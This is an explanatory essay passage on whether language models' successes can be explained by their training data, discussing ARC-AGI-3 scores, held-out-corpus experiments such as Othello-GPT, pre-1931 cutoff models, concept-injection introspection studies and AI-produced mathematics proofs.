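People's performance also depends on content. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas mention adults who can define an even number but mistake 798 for an odd one. Anyone who adopts their definition of pattern matching can say that a model is matching patterns, but that doesn't show the model does less than a person would.

They also let a model play The Gostak, a text adventure written in an invented language. Whenever the game couldn't interpret the model's input, it printed "That's not a dape I recognise", and the model inferred that a dape is a valid command. Its other definitions were vaguer. For example, it took "distim" to mean activating or interacting with objects.

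### Games nobody has published

The first two versions of ARC-AGI, a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, used puzzles with fixed grids. The third, ARC-AGI-3, consists of interactive environments that no test-taker has seen before (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes them as small games in which the player must discover both the rules and the goal.

The score depends on how quickly the player learns. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts every action a player takes when first playing a game, including those spent finding out how it works. It then compares the number of actions for each completed level with a human baseline. A level is worth from 0%, for very inefficient play, to 115%, for play more efficient than the baseline. The score for a game is a weighted average over its levels, and the final score is the average over all games, limited to 100%. A model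 that took 400 actions to finish a level that people finish in 40 would get little credit for it, so a total of 1% doesn't mean that a model won one game in a hundred.

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* had concluded from models' results on a preview that they could not learn independently. Later results soon contradicted this. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), ARC Prize reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

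On the same day, ARC Prize reported a second score for GPT-6 Astra of 99.9%. The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a game, showing it the screen, passing on its moves and determining how much of the earlier play it can still see. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, and ARC Prize uses this score to compare GPT-6 Astra with other models. The 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing what the model can still see.

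The training data can't explain the 37.2-point difference, because the model was the same in both cases. Some of the model's losses on the Standard harness must have come from how the software handled the record of play, not from an inability to learn the games. The 99.9% is a score for the model combined with OpenAI's software, and may be a poor guide to how the model would do without it.

The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is different because it involves different models, and developers may have trained the later ones on similar material. Secrecy keeps the individual games out of the training data, as it does with sealed mathematics problems, but ARC Prize had previewed the format in July 2025. A developer could write a program that generates thousands of small games with hidden rules, then reward a model for winning. We can't tell from the scores alone whether any developer did this.

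A model that learns to work out unfamiliar games by practising on other games has learned a skill, and the people who set the human baseline had presumably played games before too. To explain such a model's success as pattern matching, a defender would need a narrower claim than that the model had seen something like the test. The claim could be, for instance, that a model can cope only with games whose mechanics, such as keys that open doors or blocks that fall, appeared in its practice games.

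ARC Prize could test this claim without seeing any company's training data, if the practice games resembled the public ones. Before ARC Prize runs a model, people would rate how many mechanics each secret game shares with the published games, and ARC Prize would check that human players find the games with unusual mechanics no harder than the others. If the narrow claim is right, the model will do well on games with familiar mechanics and fail on those with mechanics no published game has. If it does equally well on both, a defender of the claim would have to show that the developer's practice games included the unfamiliar mechanics.

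## How to withhold material from training

A newly written test may still resemble something in a corpus that no outsider has read. Researchers who train a model themselves avoid this problem because they know the corpus and choose what to leave out. If they leave out every false-belief story and the model still predicts that Marta will look for her violin in the cupboard, a defender of pattern matching can't reply that the corpus may have contained such a story.

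A held-out corpus is material that researchers deliberately leave out of training so that they can measure its effect. It differs from a hidden test set, whose items are kept secret but may still closely resemble text in the training data.

For false-belief stories, the experiment would go like this:

1. Write down what counts as an instance, such as any story in which a character acts on an outdated belief about where something is.
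2. Remove every instance from the corpus, along with near relatives such as translations and textbook discussions of the test.
3. Add other text to fill the gap, so that the amount of training stays the same.
4. Train one model on the full corpus and another on the reduced one, with the same design and settings. Repeat this from several random starting points, because two models can differ by chance.
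5. Train a third model on a corpus that lacks the same amount of unrelated text.
6. Check that the removal had an effect. The model that never read the textbook story should be worse at completing its exact wording.

The last step matters most when the score doesn't fall, because a filter that missed most of the stories would also leave the score unchanged.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model trained on everything gets 90% of new false-belief stories right, the one trained without some unrelated text gets 88%, and the one trained without false-belief stories gets 74%. Guessing would get 50%. Removing the stories then lowered accuracy by 14 points more than removing unrelated text did. But the model trained without the stories still scored 24 points above guessing, and those points must come from something else in the corpus.

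### Othello with a quarter of the games missing

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The model received only lists of moves such as "C5" and "D6", without the rules or any information about which squares are neighbours. After the model had trained on 20 million random but legal games, its top prediction for the next move in games it hadn't seen was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

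To test whether the model had simply stored the games, Li and colleagues made a new training set of 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, so a model that could only look up stored games would have had nothing to look up for games that began with C5. A model trained on this set made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time. Even if only a quarter of the test games began with C5 and all the mistakes were in those games, the error rate there would be just 0.08%.

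A defender of the pattern-matching account can point to related material that remained in the training games. Li and colleagues note that different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so some of the test positions may also have come up in training. The starting position is also symmetrical, so flipping or turning the board changes any game that begins with C5 into a game with one of the other openings. But Othello-GPT receives the squares as 60 arbitrary symbols. To use the symmetry, it would first have to work out which square corresponds to which, and that already takes much more than matching strings of moves.

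Li and colleagues also looked for a record of the board inside the network. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probe was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for a probe of an untrained network. When the researchers altered the activity so that the probe classified one disc as the other colour, the model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) mentions later work by Nanda and colleagues that found a simpler, linear form of this record. The record may be incomplete, since Vafa and colleagues found that Othello models tend to confuse positions that allow the same next moves.

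### A construction the model never read

English speakers usually say "five beautiful days", but they can also say "a beautiful five days", even though "a" doesn't normally go with a plural. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed this construction from a corpus of 100 million words, roughly as much language as a person might encounter while growing up. They found and removed 2,448 cases, or about one in every 4,700 utterances.

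They tested the models on 2,027 phrases that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that weren't in the corpus. Each phrase came with four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "a beautiful days". The model passed an item only if it gave the correct version a higher score than all four. The score was:

score = (1 / length) × log [ p(phrase | words before it) / p(phrase from word frequencies alone) ]

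Dividing by the second probability prevents a phrase from scoring well just because it consists of common words.

Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the items, and models trained without the construction passed 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, the probability of winning four coin tosses in a row. 20% seems a better baseline, because a model that scored the five versions at random would rank the correct one first that often. The 47% is far above both. Simple programs that predict words from counts of two-word or four-word sequences passed none of the items.

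Another version of the corpus replaced each instance of the construction with a scrambled one, such as "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this version passed only 37% of the items for the scrambled pattern, which appeared many times in their training data, but about 43% of the items for the real construction, which never appeared there. They must have learned the real construction from something else in English.

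To test whether related phrases help models learn a construction missing from their training data, Misra and Mahowald removed the construction's relatives as well, including phrases that treat a plural amount as a single thing, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way to go". Models trained without this kind of phrase gave the unseen construction a 36.5% lower probability on average. Removing a much larger random set of sentences had a smaller effect.

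The phrase closest in wording to "a beautiful five days" is "the beautiful five days". Removing phrases of this kind from the training data made almost no difference, so counting shared words would have identified the wrong phrases as the ones the models learned from. In the corpus, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers do. When the researchers removed sentences until the two were equally common, the models' scores for the construction fell sharply. The models seem to have used both this difference in frequency and the more abstract similarity to "a few days".

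### When models fail on what was left out

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, also withheld material, and their models failed almost completely. They trained models on strings of letters and two operations, which we can call "replace" and "move". "Replace" changes each letter to the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Move" shifts the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem named two operations, and the model had to write down the result of the first before giving the answer.

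On pairs of operations that it had practised, a model got everything right. Zhao and colleagues then trained models on one or three of the four possible pairs and tested them on a pair they had left out:

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Correct steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| replace-replace, replace-move, move-replace | move-move | 100% | 0.01% |
| replace-move, move-replace, move-move | replace-replace | 100% | 0.01% |
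| replace-move | move-replace | 0% | 100% |

If the model is asked to move the first letter of APPLE to the end, twice, it should write PPLEA and then PLEAP. Zhao and colleagues explain that it falls back on the most similar pair of operations it knows. It would then write PPLEA correctly but shift each letter 13 places through the alphabet in the second step, giving CCYRN.

The odd-looking last row makes sense because the two operations give the same result in either order. A model that carried out the familiar pair in the familiar order would get every answer right, even though all its intermediate steps would be wrong.

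Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters. Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is "a brittle mirage" when a model is given data unlike the data it was trained on.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the other two experiments unless we look at what remained in training. Othello-GPT was trained on millions of games in which the same rule applied all over the board. The English corpus contained over 60,000 phrases that treat a plural amount as a single thing. Zhao and colleagues' models were trained on at most three pairs of operations. When the missing pair was move-move, only "replace" ever followed "move" in training. Training could not favour the better rule, "do what the second instruction says", because "after a move, always replace" fitted every example equally well.

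If there were fifty operations and training included 2,400 of the 2,500 possible pairs, a model that didn't learn the general rule would have to memorise many separate habits. If Zhao and colleagues are right that distance from the training data determines whether a model succeeds, models should still fail on the other hundred pairs. Misra and Mahowald's results suggest that they might not. Models trained on varied examples of "a beautiful five days" generally assigned higher probabilities to new examples than models trained on a similar number of repetitive ones.

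Zhao and colleagues also found that about 0.015% of the withheld material was enough for a model to generalise quickly to the missing pair. They take this as a sign that generalisation depends on similar examples. The result also fits the view that the model could already carry out both operations and only needed evidence that one of them could be applied twice in a row.

They back up their account with a theorem, which says that, with high probability,

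test error ≤ training error + 2B × Δ + a term that shrinks with more data

B is the largest possible error on one item. Δ measures how much the test data differ from the training data, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The theorem sets an upper limit on the error, but it doesn't predict that the error will be large. If no test item could have occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, which is twice the worst error possible, so the theorem rules out nothing. Othello-GPT made hardly any mistakes on games that begin with C5, even though its training set contained no such games and Δ was therefore 1.

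### Models whose reading stops at a date

Some researchers withhold everything written after a certain year. For *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They asked it to write programs in Python, which appeared in 1991. They gave it a few Python functions as examples in the prompt and allowed it 100 attempts at each problem.

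The model, talkie, solved a few problems, though far fewer than models trained on the web. All its correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example in the prompt. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forwards, and talkie wrote the decoding function by copying that function and changing a plus to a minus.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But the model could be using a cruder trick, since it could have learned from many old books that subtraction reverses addition. A better test would be a function that multiplies by 3 and then adds 5. To undo it, a program has to subtract 5 and then divide by 3, so a model that only swaps each operation for its opposite, without reversing their order, will get it wrong.

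Researchers have also proposed withholding a scientific discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, the journalist 张 (2026) relays a Nature report on the first such attempts. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900, then gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a lift and descriptions of some observations that led to modern physics. The model mostly failed, but it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon.

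That answer is weak evidence of discovery. Newton had described light as a stream of particles two centuries earlier, so the corpus probably contained a related idea. Someone who knows the right theory will also notice one good sentence among many bad ones. To guard against this, Hla could mix the model's statements with wrong ones from the same period and ask physicists to pick out the promising ones without knowing which came from the model.

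#### How later text gets in

A cutoff date is only as reliable as the dates in the library records. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* explains that a book from 1925 may have a preface from 1960, and that catalogues sometimes list the wrong year. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could identify the US president in 1936 and the laws he had signed, and the current version has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, one of Hla's models, his standard GPT-1900 base model includes some data from after 1900.

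In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) traced two leaks to their sources. Their model, TypewriterLM, was supposed to contain no information from after 1913, but it contained information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The library's date for a journal or other series could be the year the series began, so later volumes passed the filter.

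Modern models can also introduce later knowledge. Levine and colleagues found that the newest software for transcribing scanned pages tends to insert modern facts. They also used Anthropic's Claude models to judge talkie's answers and converse with it during its later training, after which the smaller version of talkie produced answers in lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter, training TypewriterLM only on replies whose words all came from an old source passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

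To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked several models about 1,744 historical events. On their more lenient criterion, talkie gave some correct information about 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. For one version of TypewriterLM, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%. TypewriterLM seems to leak less, but it also retains less of its training text. Dividing the second figure by the first adjusts for this and gives 1.7% for talkie and 3.0% for TypewriterLM. These ratios probably still underestimate leakage, since a model is less likely to retain an event that only one stray volume mentions.

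How much leaked material matters depends on the test. Text about the United Nations doesn't help a model write Python, but one physics journal from 1920 could invalidate a test of whether it can rediscover general relativity.

#### Comparing them with modern models

Levine and colleagues trained a second model on modern web text, using the same design and amount of computation as talkie. The two models did about equally well on language and arithmetic. The modern model did better on general knowledge, but removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 cut that gap by about half.

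But the twins differ in more than the date of their training text. Old books have to be scanned, and in one experiment, a model trained on text from ordinary scanning software achieved only 30% of the performance it would have achieved with human transcriptions. Simple corrections raised this to 70%. The style of the questions also affects scores. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of common sense in nineteenth-century prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, fell from 48.2% to 41.2%. *Chronologic* (2026) similarly found that models trained mainly on recent text can do worse than guessing at recognising authentic answers from the past, because they assign a higher probability to modern wording.

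TypewriterLM scored 27.9% on a set of difficult school science questions, about the same as GPT-2 XL. Most of these questions have four possible answers, so guessing would get about 25%. Luo and colleagues also see the 27.9% as a sign of reasoning ability, but the model's 43.3% on the easier set is better evidence.

A series of models with different cutoffs would allow cleaner comparisons. Researchers in Zurich have built one, Ranke-4B, which according to daily.dev has cutoffs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. If the 1933 version can do something that the 1929 version can't, the additional text is the likely cause. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) extends the method to a model of Classical Chinese.

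### Keeping a system from talk of consciousness

As Grzankowski and colleagues accept, a model's training data can explain why it claims to have conscious experiences. In 2017 the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a test that would remove this explanation. Developers would keep an AI system away from the internet and from human writing about consciousness. Examiners would then ask it whether it thinks of itself as anything more than its physical parts, and whether it can make sense of stories in which people swap bodies or survive death. The most impressive result would be a system that raised such ideas without prompting.

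In 2021 the philosophers David Billy Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel objected that the test has an audience problem. People want such a test because they suspect that a machine could act conscious without being conscious, perhaps because of how it is built. But the same suspicion applies to a machine that passes, since a construction that could produce intelligent conversation without experience could also produce talk about experience without it. Udell and Schwitzgebel still considered the proposal progress, since it could convince theorists who don't share that suspicion.

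It is also unclear what to remove from a language model's training data. Taking out philosophy and neuroscience would leave novels that describe loneliness, and taking out the novels too would still leave words like "see", "want" and "hurt". A model trained on none of this material might not understand the examiners' questions, so we would learn little from its failure. A cutoff date wouldn't help either, because people have written about souls and dreams for thousands of years.

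Researchers could first try the method on an inner state they can check, such as uncertainty. They could remove all talk of being unsure from the training data and see whether the model still indicates in some way that it is unsure of an answer. They could then compare these indications with the probabilities it gave to the possible answers.

### Planting a concept

Researchers can also put something into a model that it could not have learned about from any text. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this by altering a model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text. He first identified the pattern of activations for a concept, such as amphitheatres, then added it while the model was answering a question about whether it noticed an "injected thought". The model could learn the sentence "I detect an injected thought" from its training corpus, but it couldn't learn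 from the corpus when someone has injected one or what it is about.

Anthropic reported that the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Opus 4.1 never claimed to notice anything when Lindsey had planted nothing, although some other models did. If the pattern was too strong, the model just talked about the concept.

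With a hit rate of 20% and no false alarms, a "yes" is strong evidence that there was something to notice, but a "no" means very little. If Lindsey planted a concept in half of the trials, the probability that he had done so after a "no" would be

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44

which is only slightly lower than the 0.5 we started with.

The model could have succeeded without observing its own state, for example by reading its own answer. In one trial, it first denied detecting anything, then mentioned amphitheatres, and then said it had detected a thought about amphitheatres. Anyone reading the transcript could have worked that out, so only reports that come before the model has mentioned the concept should count.

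Another explanation is that the planted pattern produces the report directly. A pattern for amphitheatres makes the word "amphitheatres" more likely, so naming the concept proves little. It is less clear why the pattern would make the model say "yes" when asked whether someone had interfered with it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports an argument that detecting the interference is therefore a better test than naming the concept.

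The same paper describes a third explanation by Lederman and Mahowald, "probability matching". When the pattern for amphitheatres is active, a model gives higher probability to text about amphitheatres, so ordinary text becomes unusual by comparison. The model may be detecting that mismatch rather than its own altered state. Researchers could test this by planting the concept while the model is reading an article about amphitheatres. If the explanation is right, the text should no longer be unusual, and the model should detect the planted concept much less often.

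In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in an earlier part of a conversation with Qwen-32B, an open model. The model reported them only 0.3% of the time. When the researchers added a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, the rate rose to 39.9%, while false alarms, where the model reported a concept although none had been planted, rose by only 0.6%. This counts against the deflationary explanation that the document simply taught the model to answer "yes", because false alarms should then have risen just as much.

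They also measured how much information the model's answers contained about which of nine concepts they had planted. With the document, the answers contained 1.05 bits, about a third of the log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits needed to identify one of nine equally likely concepts. That is more than a vague sense that something was wrong would provide, but too little to identify the concept reliably.

Rivera and Africa trained models to detect planted concepts, as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also reports. Their best model detected up to 95.5% of the concepts they had left out of this training and named 71.2%, without false alarms. The models can't have learned those concepts one by one, so they must have learned some general way to detect interference. But they could have done this by noticing unusual text, so the result doesn't rule out Lederman and Mahowald's explanation. None of these experiments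 tests whether a model feels anything.

### Cost, small models and leftovers

Withholding material takes a lot of computation because researchers have to train a new model for every change to the corpus. Misra and Mahowald trained three models on each version of their corpus, and they list the computation required as a limitation even though their models were small. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that measure, retraining a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 36 times as much computation as training talkie, and the largest commercial models need far more.

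Teaching an existing model something new and withholding part of it takes less compute than training a model from scratch. Zhao and colleagues did this with two open models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. At first, the models answered the letter problems at random, so pretraining hadn't taught them the task. After further training, they showed much the same pattern of successes and failures as the small models. This method works for invented tasks, but not for material such as false-belief stories, which are already in any pretrained model's training data.

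When a small model stands in for a large one, its successes are more informative than its failures. Othello-GPT is tiny, and it shows that training on sequences alone can produce more than a store of sequences. If a small model fails, a larger one may still succeed. Levine and colleagues, for example, found that their historical models improved slowly but steadily at Python with size. But a small model's success doesn't prove that a larger model works the same way, since the larger model has more room to memorise.

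Filters also miss cases, but researchers can estimate how many and test whether the missed cases matter. In a sample that Misra and Mahowald checked by hand, their filter caught 17 of 18 cases. At that rate, it would have missed about 144 in the whole corpus. To be safe, they assumed 300. They replaced real phrases in the corpus with 300 scrambled ones and tested whether so few examples would teach a model the scrambled pattern. The scores hardly changed, so 300 leftover cases of the real construction probably couldn't explain the 47% either.

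A defender can still say that related material remained in the corpus. This will be true of any experiment with ordinary language, because a corpus without anything related to the test would be too small to teach a model to read the questions. Researchers who control the corpus can test this reply, but only if the defender says which material taught the model, so that they can remove it and train another. For example, someone who thinks that models learned to accept "a beautiful five days" from phrases like "a few days" can predict a lower score for a model trained without those phrases. That prediction would have been right, but the same prediction about "the beautiful five days" would have been wrong.

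## When a further appeal to the training data is legitimate

Researchers can seldom train a new model to settle an argument. More often, a defender of the pattern-matching account responds to a surprising result with a new assumption about the training data. Such assumptions have been right often enough that banning them would be a mistake, so we need a rule for telling the good ones from the bad.

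Popper allowed scientists to save a theory with an auxiliary assumption if the addition made the theory easier to refute. Imre Lakatos, his colleague at the London School of Economics, also wanted the amended theory to predict something new, and some of those predictions to come true. If a theory's supporters keep adding assumptions that only catch up with results already known, Lakatos called their research programme degenerating. Put together, their advice comes to this:

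Adding an assumption to save an explanation is legitimate only if someone could check the assumption without relying on the result it is meant to explain, and the assumption predicts something nobody has observed yet.

An assumption that passes is worth testing, but it may still be false.

### Neptune and Vulcan

In the early nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet had to be. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle searched there from the Berlin Observatory and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted place. The planets all stay close to a single 360-degree band around the sky, so a random guess along the band would come that close only about once in 180 tries.

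Mercury's orbit also differed from predictions. Its closest point to the Sun was advancing slightly faster than predicted, by 43 seconds of arc per century on the modern figure. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that one or more unseen bodies were circling between Mercury and the Sun. A country doctor said he had seen such a planet cross the Sun, and it became known as Vulcan. Le Verrier later predicted that it might cross again on 22 March 1877, but observers saw nothing. Two astronomers thought they had spotted it during the eclipse of 1878, but nobody could find it at later eclipses. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the 43 seconds without an extra planet.

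It was legitimate for Le Verrier to propose a second unseen planet, Vulcan, because astronomers could look for it without relying on Mercury's orbit, and he told them when to look. The proposal would have become illegitimate if its supporters had responded to every failed search by claiming the planet was smaller and darker, until no telescope could have found it.

Research mathematics is a good place to apply the rule to language models, because mathematicians publish their proofs with a date and can usually agree on whether a proof is correct. Over the past year, people who credit a model's proofs to existing text have had three explanations to fall back on, each harder to refute than the one before:

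1. Someone had already published the proof.
2. Someone had published a proof of something very similar.
3. The model combined techniques that were already known.

### Solutions already in print

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a list of them online. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sebastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted on 12 October 2025 that GPT-5 had "solved" problem 339 by realising that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. The mathematician Mark Sellke then reported that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, restated this as "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

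Bloom called that "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to eWeek, he explained that "open" on his site means only that he hasn't seen a paper with a solution, and that GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about. Weil deleted his post. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* adds that the researchers admitted their mistake.

This appeal to existing text easily satisfies the rule, because anyone can read the papers and check their dates without knowing what GPT-5 wrote. The explanation also predicts that the model will have no such success with problems whose solutions nobody has published.

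The papers may not have been in the training data, though. Bubeck had praised GPT-5 for literature search, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, wrote that the system had, roughly speaking, crawled the web for solutions. If so, GPT-5 could have found the papers while it was answering. A defender would then be right to say that the solutions were published, but might be wrong to say that they were in the training data.

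Over the next few months, AI tools helped mathematicians mark about 100 Erdős problems as solved. Most of that help was again literature search, but in many cases a model had combined existing theorems, and the first explanation doesn't cover those cases.

### Answers under seal

Researchers can rule out a published solution by using problems that somebody has solved but whose solutions are not yet published. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research with encrypted answers, which they unlocked on 13 February. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) describe the questions and their own tests of Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. They put each question to the models with two prompts, and in one they told the model not to search the web.

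The mathematician who had contributed each question commented on the best answers. For half of the questions, the comments point to a text close to the answer:

| Question | Verdict on the best answers | Text close to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not a proof: it cited a rough sketch as if it were a detailed one | The sketch, on the contributor's own homepage |
| 3 | A trivial solution that the question had excluded, or an answer to a different problem | A paper that solves the different problem |
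| 5 | Essentially correct statement, with some of the proof sketchy or garbled | An earlier paper whose outline the human proof also follows |
| 9 | Essentially correct, by a different argument from the contributor's | A 2024 theorem about a simpler case |
| 10 | Correct, and more efficient than the contributor's | A 2016 paper that contains the main idea |

The proof sketch for question 1 had leaked onto the internet, although Abouzaid and colleagues had said that the answers had never appeared there. A sceptic who doubted their claim was therefore right about one question in ten. The sketch didn't help the model much. Martin Hairer, who had written it, rejected the model's answer because the sketch was far from a publishable proof.

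The two best answers, to questions 9 and 10, both closely resembled published work. Tammy Kolda, who contributed question 10, found the 2016 paper by searching for a likely phrase, though she couldn't be sure it was the model's source. The failure on question 3 also fits the second explanation. These models sometimes solved a familiar problem similar to the one they had been given, much like the models that gave the traditional answer to the altered surgeon riddle.

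On the other five questions, the best answers had serious errors or gaps, or solved an easier problem. One model replied only that it couldn't answer question 6. But OpenAI reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that an unreleased model had produced proofs for questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 that were very likely correct. OpenAI had at first also believed the model's proof for question 2, but withdrew it after reading the official commentary. Anyone defending the second explanation now needs to identify the papers that made questions 4 and 6 easy.

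Another possible explanation is that people helped. OpenAI says its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked the model to clarify proofs after experts had commented, and for some questions picked the best of a few attempts. Complete transcripts would show how much this mattered.

The organisers dealt with this in a second round, for which they ran all the systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the ten new problems. The organisers first tried candidate problems on several models and discarded two because the answers followed quickly from existing papers. Before the test, each contributor also wrote down what was new in the proof and how hard the problem was. Expert referees then graded 39 solutions from four systems without knowing which system had written which. At least one system passed on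 seven of the ten problems.

The second explanation succeeds most clearly on Richard Schwartz's problem. He had proved that a paper Möbius band, a strip joined into a loop with a half twist, must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For the test, he changed the kind of surface so that nobody could just quote this theorem. He wrote beforehand that a solver would need either to find a new proof or to recognise his paper and translate its argument. He thought a good graduate student who knew the paper might solve the problem fairly quickly, but that it could take years without the paper. He said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct proof unlike his own.

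Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his proof. Several solutions used his terminology and even his letter labels without citing him. Schwartz had named the relevant text before anyone ran the test, so he can't have picked it afterwards for its resemblance to the solutions.

By contrast, one system solved problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, with an approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. The problem's contributors had written that the classical methods don't apply because one term in the equation is too irregular. Abouzaid and colleagues also report novel arguments for problems 3 and 9, but found that systems did best when a problem resembled results already in the literature. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes First Proof as a test on "genuinely novel mathematics", which fits problem 5 much better than Schwartz's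 problem.

A defender might still find a similar published proof for problem 5. To show that the similarity explains the success, the defender should search just as hard for a similar proof for problem 4, on which no system made substantial progress. Suppose a search finds similar published proofs for eight of ten problems that a model solved. If an equally thorough search also finds them for eight of ten problems that the model failed to solve, similarity doesn't explain which problems the model solved.

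### Problems that nobody had solved

A benchmark's answers can leak even if they are encrypted, unless nobody has solved its problems yet. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), dated 1 September, introduced a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain that Bloom chose them for interest and difficulty from the 652 problems still open on his site.

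Each model got one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It could use an offline collection of papers but not the internet. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, disproving number 74 and proving number 126. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

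Epoch AI also gave GPT-6 Astra attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Including these, it solved five problems at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000. The extra attempts don't count towards its score because they didn't follow the fixed procedure.

Epoch AI slightly overstates the case when it says that a model whose training data end before August 2026 cannot have learned a solution, since nobody knew of one then. The events of October 2025 showed that a problem can stay on Bloom's list because he has missed a paper. That is less likely for these 68 problems, because they are among the most interesting on the list and people had spent a year using AI tools to search for overlooked solutions. Anyone who thinks that GPT-6 Astra retrieved its disproof of problem 74 can still make the case by producing the earlier paper.

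The benchmark's design also allows for a legitimate appeal to the training data. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Future models may train on those solutions, so Epoch AI proposes to exclude any problem solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. As of that date, the latest published cutoff of any model it had tested was June 2026, before any of the problems were solved. The rule depends only on dates, so anyone can apply it without looking at the scores.

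GPT-6 Astra's 66 failures don't support a pattern-matching explanation, because mathematicians had not solved those problems either. Some of the failures may also have occurred because the model had to write its proofs in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that was only cited in the original.

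### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results, and OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the published successes cover about 9% of the problems.

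Corrections began the next day. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported at the end of November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was worried about the proofs without a Lean version.

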